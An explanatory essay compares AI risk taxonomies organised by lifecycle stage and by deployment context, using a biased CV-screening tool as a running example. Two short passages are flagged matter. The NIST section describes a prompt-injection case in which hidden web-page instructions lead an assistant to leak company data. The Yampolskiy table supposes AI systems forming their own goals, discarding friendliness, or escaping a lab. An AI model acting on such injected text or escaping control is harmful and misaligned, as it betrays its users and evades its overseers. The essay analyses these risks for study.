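# Taxonomies of AI risk by lifecycle stage and by deployment context

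## What AI risk taxonomies are for and how they can be organised

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence into named categories by a stated principle. Governments, companies and academics have published dozens. Some sort harms by lifecycle stage, meaning the phase in the making and running of a system (data collection, training, daily operation) at which a harm arises. Others sort by deployment context, meaning the setting in which people use the finished system, including the users, the task, the organisation around them and the institutions around that organisation. People who sort by stage tend to look for the fault in the data or the model and for the remedy at the company that built it, while people who sort by context look at the hospital, school or employer that deployed the system.

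Harm here means an outcome that damages people, their interests or the environment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A taxonomy lists what needs to be assessed, but somebody still has to estimate the probability and consequences of each item.

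### Uses and standards

Engineers had such lists long before AI. In aerospace and healthcare, failure mode and effects analysis starts from the ways a part or procedure can fail and works out what each failure would do. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) places AI taxonomies in that tradition and describes their uses. A company carrying out an impact assessment can use the list before launch to check whether its system could cause each harm, and auditors can use the same list afterwards. The curators of an incident database, a public collection of reported events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, need categories to count those events. Lawmakers can use the counts to set priorities. The EU's AI Act also requires some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights, and the paper offers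 its own scheme for doing so. A missing category undermines all of these uses, because auditors don't check for the harm and the database shows no cases of it, which readers may take to mean that it isn't happening.

A good taxonomy has distinct categories, covers the whole field, and leads different coders to classify the same event the same way. These aims are in tension. Abercrombie and colleagues used more than 1,500 incidents and issues from the AIAAIC Repository, a public record of AI controversies, to identify nine types of harm and sixty-nine specific harms. To cover this range, they gave up strict separation between categories. They class damage to one person's health as physical harm and damage to public health as societal harm, and one incident can carry both labels.

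Their coverage is still limited because they define harm as damage to third parties that results from the use of a system. Somebody who labels violent images so that a company can build the system is hardly a third party, and nobody is using the system yet. The authors mention that large technology companies have exploited gig workers for annotation, but they do so to explain the merits of relying on volunteers.

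Agreement between coders is easier to measure than coverage. A common statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement that coders actually show, $D_o$, with the disagreement that chance alone would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders label ten incidents as "bias" or "privacy" and disagree on two of them. If they use the two labels equally often, alpha is about 0.62. If all eight of the agreed cases are "bias", alpha drops to about −0.06, because two people who write "bias" nearly every time would agree that often by chance.

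Between February and April 2024, the working group behind the Abercrombie taxonomy produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. It used alpha, a measure of agreement between coders, to find the definitions they disagreed on. The coders belonged to the group that had written the categories, so it is unclear how consistently journalists or regulators would apply them. Coders can also agree closely on a category that isn't useful, such as "other".

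AI risk taxonomies differ widely because they serve different purposes. The Allen Institute for AI's list, *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, has 26 entries. One sorts outputs by content (sexual, hateful, violent and so on), which suits a moderation filter. Another sorts by dangerous capability, such as deception or cyber-offence, which suits a laboratory deciding what to test before release. Others sort by the point at which the engineering fails, or by who is harmed.

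### The OECD's lifecycle

For lifecycle stages, the usual reference is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. By the OECD's own account, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of the lifecycle in their laws or guidance. In its Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, the OECD (2022) names six stages:

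1. Planning and design, when somebody decides what the system is for.
2. Collecting and processing data, which includes cleaning and labelling it.
3. Building and using the model.
4. Verifying and validating, or testing whether the model does what its makers intended.
5. Deployment, when integrators put the system into service.
6. Operating and monitoring, during which the operator may at any point decide to retire the system.

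The lifecycle stages form a loop, because operating one version of a system can also serve as data collection for the next. For example, a company that runs a chatbot may collect its users' conversations and train the next version on them.

The boundaries between stages are also conventions, and they have changed. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) combined planning, data work and model building into one of four phases. Since a revision in May 2024, the OECD has listed seven phases, including retirement. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* has three: discover, operate and retire. Harm to people who label data would therefore fall under a fairly specific stage in the six-stage version, but would be grouped with many other harms under "discover" in the Australian one. Comparing counts of harms by stage therefore requires checking which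 set of stages each count uses.

Organising risks by lifecycle stage gives regulators somebody to address, because each stage has an owner. The OECD matches data collection with the people who gather, clean and label data, model building with developers, and deployment with system integrators. Regulators pay more attention to some stages than others, though. MIT researchers who maintain a repository of published AI risks used a language model to check a collection of governance documents against six lifecycle stages. Risks came up most often under deployment and operation, not under data collection. The researchers conclude that governance treats risk after the fact. The count supports a narrower conclusion because it only measures where the documents mention risks, and one binding rule on training data might do more than twenty mentions of monitoring.

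### Deployment context

Two AI systems can go through the same development stages and cause quite different harm depending on how they are used. For example, a job-seeker can use a CV-scoring model to improve an application, while an employer can use the same model to reject hundreds of applicants in a morning.

The OECD distinguishes AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field", after it. Two of the five dimensions in its 2022 framework mostly describe AI in the field. "Economic Context" covers the sector, the business function, the scale of use and whether an essential service depends on the system. "People & Planet" covers the users and everyone else the system affects, including whether they can opt out or challenge a result. The users of a bank's credit-scoring system, for example, are bank employees, but the people with most at stake are customers who may never use it.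 Researchers at Google DeepMind later split AI in the field into two layers, human interaction and effects on society, above a layer for the model's own capability.

The OECD framework lists workers among the affected groups, and one of its criteria is whether the system could automate tasks that people do now. But it applies its "People & Planet" dimension to systems in the field, after the labelling is over. Its sketch of what labour policy makers might consider includes data labelling as a source of new jobs, but doesn't address whether the work might injure labellers.

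### Four dimensions of one risk

Lifecycle stage and deployment context describe different things about a risk, and NIST's Generative AI Profile separates them. It has four dimensions along which a risk can vary.

| Dimension | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | When the risk arises | Design, development, deployment, operation, decommissioning |
| Scope | How far it reaches | One model or system, one application, or an "ecosystem" beyond any single organisation |
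| Source | What brings it about | The model's design, training or operation; its inputs or outputs; human behaviour; interaction between people and the system |
| Time scale | How quickly it appears | Abruptly or over a long period |

A risk's position on one dimension does not determine its position on the others. For example, two risks can both arise in operation but differ in source, scope and timescale. In the first, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page leaks a company's data. The source is a hostile person, the scope is one system, and the attack takes minutes. In the second, the company's staff come to trust the assistant's summaries more than they should. The source is the interaction between people and the system, the scope is a particular use, and the damage may take years to show. NIST describes both kinds of risk but does not assign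 them fixed positions, because the position depends on the model and how people use it.

NIST then defines twelve risks, which are not organised along a single dimension. Some labels refer to an outcome, some to the thing at risk, and some to a source. The twelve are information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (confident falsehood); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenization; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration, which concerns parts and data from suppliers.

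None of NIST's twelve risk categories names harm to workers. NIST gives labour markets as an example of ecosystem-level scope, and notes in a footnote that few studies had yet examined how generative AI affects them. The bias category would cover a discriminatory hiring system. The human-AI category covers over-reliance in the sense of misplaced trust, not workers' loss of skill. NIST comes closest to addressing such harm in its suggested actions, where it advises organisations to assess health effects on people exposed to sexually explicit, offensive or violent material during training and maintenance. "Labor practices" appears once, in a list of supply-chain risks to test that also includes hardware vulnerabilities and data privacy compliance. Another suggested action is to document the instructions given to data annotators, which would give an auditor more information about the data than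 about the annotators.

The profile's remit partly explains why it has no category for lost jobs or for data workers. NIST limited it to risks that already had evidence in July 2024, and its working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. The profile is also voluntary guidance for individual organisations, and no organisation manages a labour market. This is a better reason for omitting lost jobs than for omitting data workers, whom the organisation or its supplier pays. The omissions may be temporary, because in December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the general framework that the profile accompanies, called the SI (for "super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0.

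### Origin, realisation and control

"The stage at which a risk arises" can mean several things. The stage of origin is the lifecycle stage where the cause of a harm first enters. The point of realisation is the time and place where somebody suffers the harm. A point of control is a place where somebody could still prevent or reduce the harm, and there may be more than one.

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that ranks CVs and trains it on ten years of hiring decisions at companies that preferred men, so the bias enters with the data. The firm is the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market. A retailer buys the tool and becomes the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Of a thousand job applicants, half of them women and all about equally qualified, the tool passes 100 men and 60 women on to a recruiter. The harm occurs at the retailer, during operation,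 perhaps two years after anyone last worked on the training data.

Several parties have some control over the risk. The provider could have corrected the data or, failing that, compared pass rates for men and women during validation. The retailer cannot correct the data, but it can compare pass rates among its own applicants, have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected CVs, or stop using the tool. The rejected applicant can do very little, because a single unfair rejection looks just like an ordinary one. Such a case fits the principle in the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* that each actor is accountable for the proper functioning of its systems according to its role, its context and its ability to act.

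A taxonomy organised by stage of origin would put this case under data collection, while one organised by deployment context would put it under discrimination in employment. Both classifications are correct, because the first identifies where the bias entered and the second where it caused harm. People using the two taxonomies would have a real dispute only if one of them insisted that the remedy must be applied at the point the label names. It can be applied elsewhere. The retailer's check on pass rates would catch a fault that came from the provider's data, and clean data would not help a woman whom the retailer then screens out with its own filter, such as one against gaps in employment.

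### Five harms to workers

Harm to workers is a demanding test for any of these schemes, because it occurs while companies build systems, where employers use them, and in labour markets that no single system controls. Five cases cover that range:

- Data workers, the people who label data, rate model outputs or moderate content, may earn very little or suffer psychological injury from the material they handle.
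- A biased CV screen, like the retailer's, shuts qualified people out of a job.
- Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers, can push people to work faster and under constant watch.
- Capability erosion is the gradual loss of workers' skill, judgement or ability to check a system they rely on.
- Jobs disappear, or employers never create them, when firms choose automation (AI that does a task without the worker) over augmentation (AI that helps the worker do it), and a person whom nobody ever hired has no incident to report.

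## Sources of harm in the machine learning pipeline

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, consider "the data were biased" too vague a diagnosis to act on, though it is the quick explanation for the CV screen that passed 100 men and 60 women. They open with an example of two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker has a model that predicts from CVs and human ratings who would make a good lab technician, and it gives women lower scores. He collects more women's CVs too, but nothing changes. Adding data helped the medical model because its data had contained too few women, whereas the problem in the hiring data was skewed ratings, and the co-worker had collected more of them.

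Suresh and Guttag, computer scientists at MIT, distinguish seven sources of harm and link each to a stage of the machine learning pipeline, from generating data to making decisions about people. Their framework is a clear early account of AI harm by lifecycle stage. They call all seven sources "biases", mainly to follow existing usage, but acknowledge that the word is overloaded.

### From applicant to decision

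The framework treats the pipeline as a chain of functions:

$$s: X_N \to X_n,\; Y_N \to Y_n \qquad r: X \to X' \qquad t: Y \to Y'$$

$$f_{\text{ideal}}: X \to Y \qquad f_{\text{actual}}: X' \to Y'$$

$$k: (f_{\text{actual}}, X'_m, Y'_m) \to E \qquad h: (f_{\text{actual}}, x, z) \to d$$

In the CV screen, $X$ is applicants' skills and experience, and $Y$ is how well each applicant would do the job. Nobody can observe either directly. The sampling function $s$ selects, from a target population of $N$ people, the $n$ people whose records the software firm holds. Then $r$ turns $X$ into data a computer can read, $X'$, such as job titles and dates, and $t$ turns $Y$ into a recorded label, $Y'$, here the rating from 1 to 5 that past recruiters gave each applicant. The firm would like to learn $f_{\text{ideal}}$ but can only learn $f_{\text{actual}}$. To test the model, the firm uses $k$ to compute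 a measure of quality, $E$, on $m$ test cases that may come from a different source. Finally, $h$ combines the model, a new applicant $x$ and the circumstances $z$, such as how many CVs a recruiter has time for, into a decision $d$.

The framework took almost three years to reach this form. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) first listed five sources of harm, and its notation ended with the test, $k$. A later draft under the same title added deployment bias as a sixth source. The 2021 version added learning bias and the function $h$, which extended the notation to the employer.

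### Seven sources in one CV screen

All the numbers in this example are invented. The firm trains its tool on 20,000 past applications, 18,000 from men and 2,000 from women.

Historical bias arises when the world as it is or was leads a model to do harm, even if the data are perfectly sampled and measured. Suppose the companies in the data promoted 30% of their male staff to deputy manager, but only 15% of women with the same ability. The CVs record this correctly, so a model that rewards deputy experience reproduces the companies' preference for men. A model can therefore reflect the world accurately and still do harm. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should therefore show 5% women. They leave that decision to the people it affects, because it can't be derived from the data.

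Representation bias occurs when the sample contains too few examples of a group and the model then works badly for that group. The firm may have drawn its data from engineering companies when the retailer's applicants come from shops, or kept only the CVs of people who reached an interview. A group can also be so small in the population that even perfect sampling yields few examples. For instance, the data might include only 50 women who had returned from a career break, which is too few for the model to learn what a good returner's CV looks like.

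Measurement bias enters when somebody chooses or records a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing they care about. If past recruiters rated women half a point lower than men who did equally well on the same work test, for example, the rating means something different for each sex. Suresh and Guttag give another workplace example, in which an employer uses counted errors as a proxy for the quality of factory work. Managers who watch one site more closely will count more errors there, and may respond by watching it even more closely. Measurement bias also covers the cognitive biases of crowd workers who label data. Suresh and Guttag's framework treats these workers as a possible source of error, but it does not cover harm they suffer while labeling, because it deals with "downstream" harm.

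Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups in which the same input means different things. Suppose a six-month gap in a man's CV usually follows a dismissal and goes with a rating 0.6 points lower, while a gap in a woman's CV is usually parental leave and goes with no difference in rating. If gaps are equally common in both groups, a single model trained on data that are 90% male will deduct $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.54$ points from the predicted rating of everyone with a gap.

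Learning bias arises when a modelling choice widens differences in performance between groups. The firm is choosing between two models and counts a prediction as correct when it matches the recruiter's decision to invite or reject. Model A is right for 92% of men and 72% of women, and model B for 90% of men and 86% of women. On data that are 90% male, A scores 90.0% overall and B scores 89.6%, so a firm that maximises overall accuracy picks A. Making a model smaller can have a similar effect, because a model with limited capacity stays accurate on common cases but loses accuracy on rare ones.

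Evaluation bias occurs when the test data don't resemble the people the model will be used on, or when the chosen metric hides differences in performance between groups. The firm tests model A on 1,000 CVs, 900 of them from men, and advertises 90% accuracy. At the retailer, where half the applicants are women, the figure would be 82%. Two common benchmarks for face analysis had the same fault. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of their images, so commercial products could do very badly on these women and still score well. The CV test also counts agreement with the old recruiters as accuracy, including agreement with their half-point penalty.

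Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. Courts, for instance, have used tools built to predict reoffending to help decide sentence lengths. The firm designed its CV tool to rank CVs for a recruiter who would read them all. The retailer's recruiter has time for only 160, so the retailer sets a cut-off. Suppose men's scores average 60 out of 100 and women's 56.7, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Somebody reading every CV might not notice a gap of 3.3 points. But a cut-off just above 68 lets through 20% of the men and 12% of the women, which gives the original 100 men and 60 women.

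### What more data would fix

Suppose the firm tries the co-worker's remedy and collects 16,000 more women's applications, rated by the same recruiters, so that half the applications in the training data are from women.

| Source | Would the new CVs help? | A repair aimed at the source |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Probably not | Deliberately over-sample women who did become deputy managers |
| Representation | Yes, if they include the missing kinds of applicant | Seek out CVs from returners and shop workers |
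| Measurement | No | Replace the ratings with anonymously marked work tests |
| Aggregation | Only partly | Record the reason for a gap |
| Learning | Yes, in this case | Give errors on women and men equal weight in training |
| Evaluation | Only if some go into the test set | Report accuracy by sex, on the retailer's own applicants |
| Deployment | No | Change the cut-off, or how the recruiter uses the score |

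As the measurement row shows, the co-worker was disappointed because more data doesn't correct biased ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, increasing the number of women from 2,000 to 18,000 reduces the standard error of their average rating from about 0.02 to under 0.01, but the half-point penalty remains. For aggregation, the added data shrinks the deduction for a gap from 0.54 to 0.30 points, which is still too harsh on women and is now too lenient on men. Hiding the applicant's sex from the model wouldn't help either, because the model would still treat different gaps alike. Scoring men and women by separate rules might help, but as Suresh and Guttag noted in 2019, using gender in hiring decisions can be illegal. Recording the reason for each gap avoids that problem.

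Suresh and Guttag offer no such table because they don't want to suggest that a complete set of solutions exists. Their categories also overlap. The unequal promotions to deputy manager are historical bias because the post is a fact about somebody's career, but they are also measurement bias because the post is a proxy for ability. Suresh and Guttag have moved the boundary between these two categories. In 2019 they treated both as faults in $r$ and $t$, the choice of features and labels, and thought that changing the sample would probably help with neither. By 2021 they located historical bias in the distribution of $X$ and $Y$ across the population, where deliberate over-sampling might help.

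Identifying which source caused the harm is harder. Nothing in the 20,000 records distinguishes an unfair rating from a deserved one. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as the work test, or somebody who knows how those companies treated women. The framework is good for working out what follows once the source is known, but it gives less help in identifying the source. Other researchers have still found it useful beyond hiring and medicine. For example, *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses the seven sources to study software that identifies people by voice.

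### The five abstraction traps

A deeper objection is that nobody can make a CV tool fair by repairing the tool. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment, and that calling a piece of software fair is a category error. They aimed this at research on fair machine learning in general, and presented it in the same month that the first version of the framework appeared. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that follow from the habit:

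- The framing trap is failing to model the whole system in which fairness has to hold, including the people who act on the output.
- The portability trap is reusing a tool built for one social setting in another where its assumptions fail. The same kind of algorithm can predict loan default, reoffending or a bad hire, and even two court districts may differ too much to share a tool.
- The formalism trap is taking a formula for the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. US employment regulators compare groups' selection rates against an 80% threshold, but the law then asks whether the test was job-related and whether a less discriminatory one was available.
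- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
- The solutionism trap is missing the possibility that the best solution involves no technology.

The framing trap can arise in the CV screen. Suppose the firm adjusts its tool until it recommends 80 men and 80 women, and guarantees equal pass rates. The recruiter reads the 160 CVs and, because she dislikes career gaps, drops 10 of the men and 30 of the women, so 70 men and 50 women get interviews. The guarantee holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the interviews. Selbst and colleagues make the same point about judges who see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. If judges follow the score only some of the time, a guarantee about racial disparity in the scores is weak evidence about who goes to jail.

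Ripple effects take longer to appear. After a year, applicants have learned that the phrase "team leadership" raises their scores, and those who can afford it pay a CV-writing service to put it in. Selbst and colleagues call this reactivity, and compare it to people gaming their credit scores. The recruiter's manager has begun asking her to justify every low-scoring applicant she invites, so she invites fewer. Head office may use the scores to justify taking hiring away from the shops. Similarly, when two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians who were already at odds fought over who could run the machines and interpret the results.

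Selbst and colleagues suggest working through the traps in reverse, so that the retailer would first ask whether it needs a scoring tool at all. An engineer who starts with the model and works outwards doesn't face that question. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the traps to fields beyond fairness research, including AI safety, and argues that safety researchers consider ripple effects only in a narrow, formal way.

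### Whether one deployment stage is enough

The 2021 framework addresses much of this. Suresh and Guttag cite the framing trap in their definition of deployment bias, and they use $h$ to represent a person who makes the final decision from a prediction. The recruiter who drops 30 women and the retailer's cut-off both fit into $h$. Their pipeline diagram is a loop in which decisions affect the world that the next dataset describes. They also accept that it is sometimes better not to deploy a system.

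Still, the final function doesn't cover everything the retailer does with the tool. The retailer decides whether a rejected applicant can complain, but a complaint comes after $d$, where the notation ends. It also decides whether to buy the tool, well before there is any score to misuse. When applicants rewrite their CVs to get higher scores from the tool, they change $r$, the relation between skills and CV text. This effect of deployment then appears as measurement bias the next time the firm collects data. The loop in the diagram allows for this, but somebody looking only at the final stage would miss it.

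The suggested fixes are also limited. For deployment bias, Suresh and Guttag propose interpretable models, and interfaces that help users understand uncertainty and weigh a prediction against other information. The provider would have to build all of these. A retailer using a hiring tool would learn little from the list about what to change in its own staffing, cut-offs or appeals, even if the law places duties on it as an employer.

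A Dutch case shows how much can go missing under the heading of deployment. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the setting of an AI system into four frames: the algorithm, its operation by staff, the organisation around them, and the institutions, such as laws and norms, around that. They then read the tender in which the Dutch public employment service invited suppliers to build a system for matching jobseekers with work. Each frame had a gap:

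- The tender set no measure or minimum standard for the quality of the matches.
- Caseworkers could send feedback on the results, but it was unclear whether they would be able to see why the system had suggested a match.
- Jobseekers had no complaints procedure tied to the system.
- The documents covered data protection law in detail and did not mention discrimination law.

The supplier hadn't built the system yet, so the researchers found conditions for harm but no actual harm. They also note that the service may have had a general complaints procedure elsewhere. One tender can't show how common such gaps are. But the gaps need different people to close them, and the service could have closed all four by writing a better tender before anybody trained a model. A single deployment stage is enough to record that a harm arose in use, but like "biased data", it is too coarse a category for finding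 the point of control.

### Failure modes and control loops

Safety engineers have two methods that divide this problem differently, and Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set them side by side. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the search through a system's components or steps for ways each could fail. To rank the failures, a team scores the severity, likelihood and detection of each from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores into a risk priority number:

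$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

Rismani and colleagues describe a detection scale for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) that rises with the chance of catching a fault, which would give the most obvious faults the highest priority. The usual convention gives 10 to the fault that is hardest to catch. In an invented example, a CV-screening tool sometimes reads parental leave as unemployment. The team scores this fault 7 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 8 for detection, then multiplies the scores to get 336. A CV file that won't open is just as bad for the applicant but rare and easy to spot, so it gets $7 \times 2 \times 2 = 28$. The team fixes the leave problem first. FMEA suits faults of this kind, including the basic failures to function that Raji and co-authors classify in a separate taxonomy.

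System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent and looks for their causes in the interactions between parts of the system. Here, the loss is that a qualified woman misses out on a job because of her sex. The analysts map who controls what, and what information comes back to them. The firm updates the model, the retailer's head of personnel sets the cut-off, and the recruiter chooses whom to interview. For each control action, the analysts ask whether doing it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all could cause the loss, and then work out how that failure might happen.

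Suppose applications surge before Christmas and the head of personnel raises the cut-off from 68 to 80. With the same distribution of scores, about 11 men and 5 women in every thousand applicants now get through, so women's pass rate drops from 60% of men's to about 44%. The head of personnel receives a weekly report on how long hiring takes, but nothing on pass rates. Rejected applicants never do the job, so their performance can't reveal the mistake. The model, the recruiter and the weekly report have all worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would find none. An FMEA team could catch the problem if it listed "set the cut-off" as a step, but it would have to think of the interaction unprompted, whereas in STPA the analyst draws it.

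STPA therefore deals with the part of the CV screen that $h$ compresses, and it gives the retailer a specific action, adding pass rates to the weekly report. There is little evidence that it works for AI. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies between June and August 2022, and concluded that both methods could usefully structure companies' work on social and ethical risks but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. The interviewer had just introduced the methods, so the practitioners were giving first impressions. A smaller interview study by Martelaro and co-authors, with eight participants, had concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems. Both studies collected opinions, so it remains unclear whether a team using STPA would notice the Christmas cut-off sooner than one that simply counted men and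 women every week.

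## Before or after deployment: the MIT AI Risk Repository

Suresh and Guttag's seven sources of harm are detailed enough for tracing one biased CV screen back through its pipeline, but comparing hundreds of risks from dozens of publications requires coarser categories. The AI Risk Repository, MIT's database of risks named in other people's taxonomies, divides the lifecycle only at deployment and classifies risks by whether they occur before or after it. Its researchers took this distinction from a short paper on how AI systems become dangerous.

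### Eight pathways to dangerous AI

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted systems by when and how they became dangerous. The paper, formally published in 2016, has a matrix of two stages and four causes. People can make a system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its surroundings can do so, or the system can do it independently by modifying itself. Yampolskiy gives examples for each of the eight pathways:

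| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a killer robot, or a programmer sabotages the code | A hacker flips a sign in a cancer-curing system, which then maximises cancer |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals at odds with human values | The system misinterprets a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers run a program they found in a signal from extraterrestrials | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
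| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A superhuman system discards its friendliness as an irrational bias |

Yampolskiy worries most about the top row, and argues that deliberately malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety. He accepts that the cosmic ray scenario is very unlikely.

He also admits that most of the problems in the paper would fit several categories, and he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. Undetected bugs and design mistakes, for example, appear under "after deployment", although the designers must have made them earlier. He calls the difference between the stages "very blurry" for self-improving systems, and suggests asking instead whether the system has passed human-level intelligence. The paper never defines deployment, and another of its post-deployment cases is an unsafe laboratory system that nobody meant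 to deploy but that escapes with the help of hackers or machine-rights activists.

Yampolskiy mentions employment only briefly. He places AI systems on a spectrum from completely benign to completely evil, and counts technological unemployment as a mild danger. This danger is hard to fit into the matrix, because software that replaces a payroll clerk by working as advertised hasn't become dangerous at any stage.

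### From eight pathways to three codes

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, needed a scheme that could hold every risk they had collected. They started from Yampolskiy's matrix because it was simple, well defined and among the most cited in their collection, then coded samples of risks with it and changed whatever didn't work. The coders found "cause" too broad, so they replaced it with "actor". One expert objected that people use guns to kill people but guns are not actors, and "actor" became "entity". In the final version, which they call the Causal Taxonomy, each risk gets three codes:

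- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or other.
- **Intent:** intentional if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is an unexpected one, or other.
- **Timing:** pre-deployment, post-deployment, or other.

This gives 27 possible combinations, compared with Yampolskiy's eight. The most common in the database, at 18%, is a human intentionally causing a risk after deployment, which covers most fraud and misuse. The next most common, at 14%, is an AI system unintentionally causing a risk after deployment.

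Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so Slattery and colleagues defined it as use of the product by end users, and not only by its developers. That definition moves the laboratory escape to pre-deployment, which seems right. Other cases remain awkward, such as when an AI company's accountants use an unreleased model. They are end users in one sense, but the public would say that the model isn't out yet.

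An early version of the scheme had separate timing codes for "both" and "unclear". The team merged them into "other" to keep three options per field, which saved effort but lost information. "Other" now includes the electricity that generative models consume, which is a risk during both training and use, and the bare phrase "resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", which doesn't specify when the risk occurs.

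The same team also built a Domain Taxonomy, which sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, and the typical published framework covers eight of them. The researchers built two taxonomies because some of the frameworks they read explained how risks arise while others listed outcomes, and no single set of categories could cover both.

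Neither taxonomy sorts risks by deployment context. Discrimination by an employer, a bank or a court falls under the same subdomain, "Unfair discrimination". Slattery and colleagues also left out frameworks that covered only one sector, so a taxonomy written for hospitals or for hiring would not be in the database.

### What the 62% counts

By the 2026 version, published in the journal *Patterns*, the team had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and could code 1,480 of them by entity, intent and timing. Of those 1,480, 62% were post-deployment, 13% were pre-deployment, and 25% were "other", meaning they spanned both phases or had no clear time. Depending on how many of the "other" risks spanned both phases, between 13% and 38% of the coded risks had some pre-deployment element, and between 62% and 87% had some post-deployment element.

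These are shares of entries in published lists, so they reflect what people who write taxonomies think about, not how often things go wrong or how badly. A document with eighty entries counts for more than one with five, and an entry about offensive language counts as much as one about pandemics. The imbalance is smaller when we count documents instead of entries. Of the 74 documents, 46 contain at least one pre-deployment risk and 69 contain at least one post-deployment risk.

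The choice of documents probably raised the share of risks coded as post-deployment. Slattery and colleagues excluded papers about a single category of risk and papers that discussed sources of risk in highly abstract terms. They added both rules after registering their protocol, to keep the most relevant documents. Papers on sources of risk tend to cover data and design, and Suresh and Guttag's framework is not among the 74 documents included. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues is included, but none of its risks are coded as pre-deployment, as one would expect from a scheme that defines harm as a result of using a system.

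A bigger problem is that the coders followed the wording of each source. This was a sensible rule, since it stopped them from reading their own theories into other people's lists. But consider three ways of describing the biased CV screen:

- "Training data from male-dominated firms may introduce bias" is pre-deployment.
- "The tool may reject qualified women" is post-deployment.
- "AI may be unfair to women" is other.

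All three could describe the same tool and the same thousand applicants. The repository's risks under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" are split in the same way, with 16% coded pre-deployment, 61% post-deployment and 23% other. So the timing code sometimes marks the stage when a risk originates and sometimes the stage when it is realised, and readers can't tell which from the code alone. Yampolskiy meant to record origin, though he didn't always manage it. Governance failure is the only one of the 24 subdomains in which pre-deployment is the most common code, at 40%.

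Slattery and colleagues say the right balance of attention between development and deployment would depend on evidence about frequency and severity that their review doesn't contain. But they worry that focusing too much on deployed systems may hide threats from development.

The AI Risk Repository also acknowledges that "before" and "after" fit modern practice badly, because companies deploy a model, monitor it, retrain it and deploy it again. Suppose a retailer's CV-screening tool is retrained each month on the people the retailer hired, and in the fourteenth month it picks up a bias against applicants over fifty. The bias arose after one version was deployed and before the next one was.

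It is also unclear whether two people would choose the same code. One researcher coded each risk and discussed doubtful cases with the team. The paper gives an agreement figure for screening, where two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records, but that was about which articles to include. Nobody outside the team has had their coding checked against the team's, and although there has been a usability test of the domain taxonomy, that leaves the timing codes open. Any such check would have to allow for chance. Two coders who assigned timing at random in the repository's proportions would agree on

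$$0.62^2 + 0.13^2 + 0.25^2 \approx 0.46$$

of risks, so 60% agreement would be much less impressive than it sounds.

### 958 incidents after deployment, 22 before

The AI Incident Database uses the same three codes. It classes 958 incidents as post-deployment, 22 as pre-deployment and 8 as other. That is about 44 post-deployment incidents for each pre-deployment one, compared with about five to one for the risks in the repository. The "other" code is also much rarer in the incident database, probably because a report of a real event usually shows that somebody was using the system.

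A language model assigned these codes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends the reports on each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which summarises them, picks the codes and gives a short justification. A separate request rates the severity of the harm. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. Mylius gives no error rate for timing, and advises readers to treat patterns in the data as illustrative.

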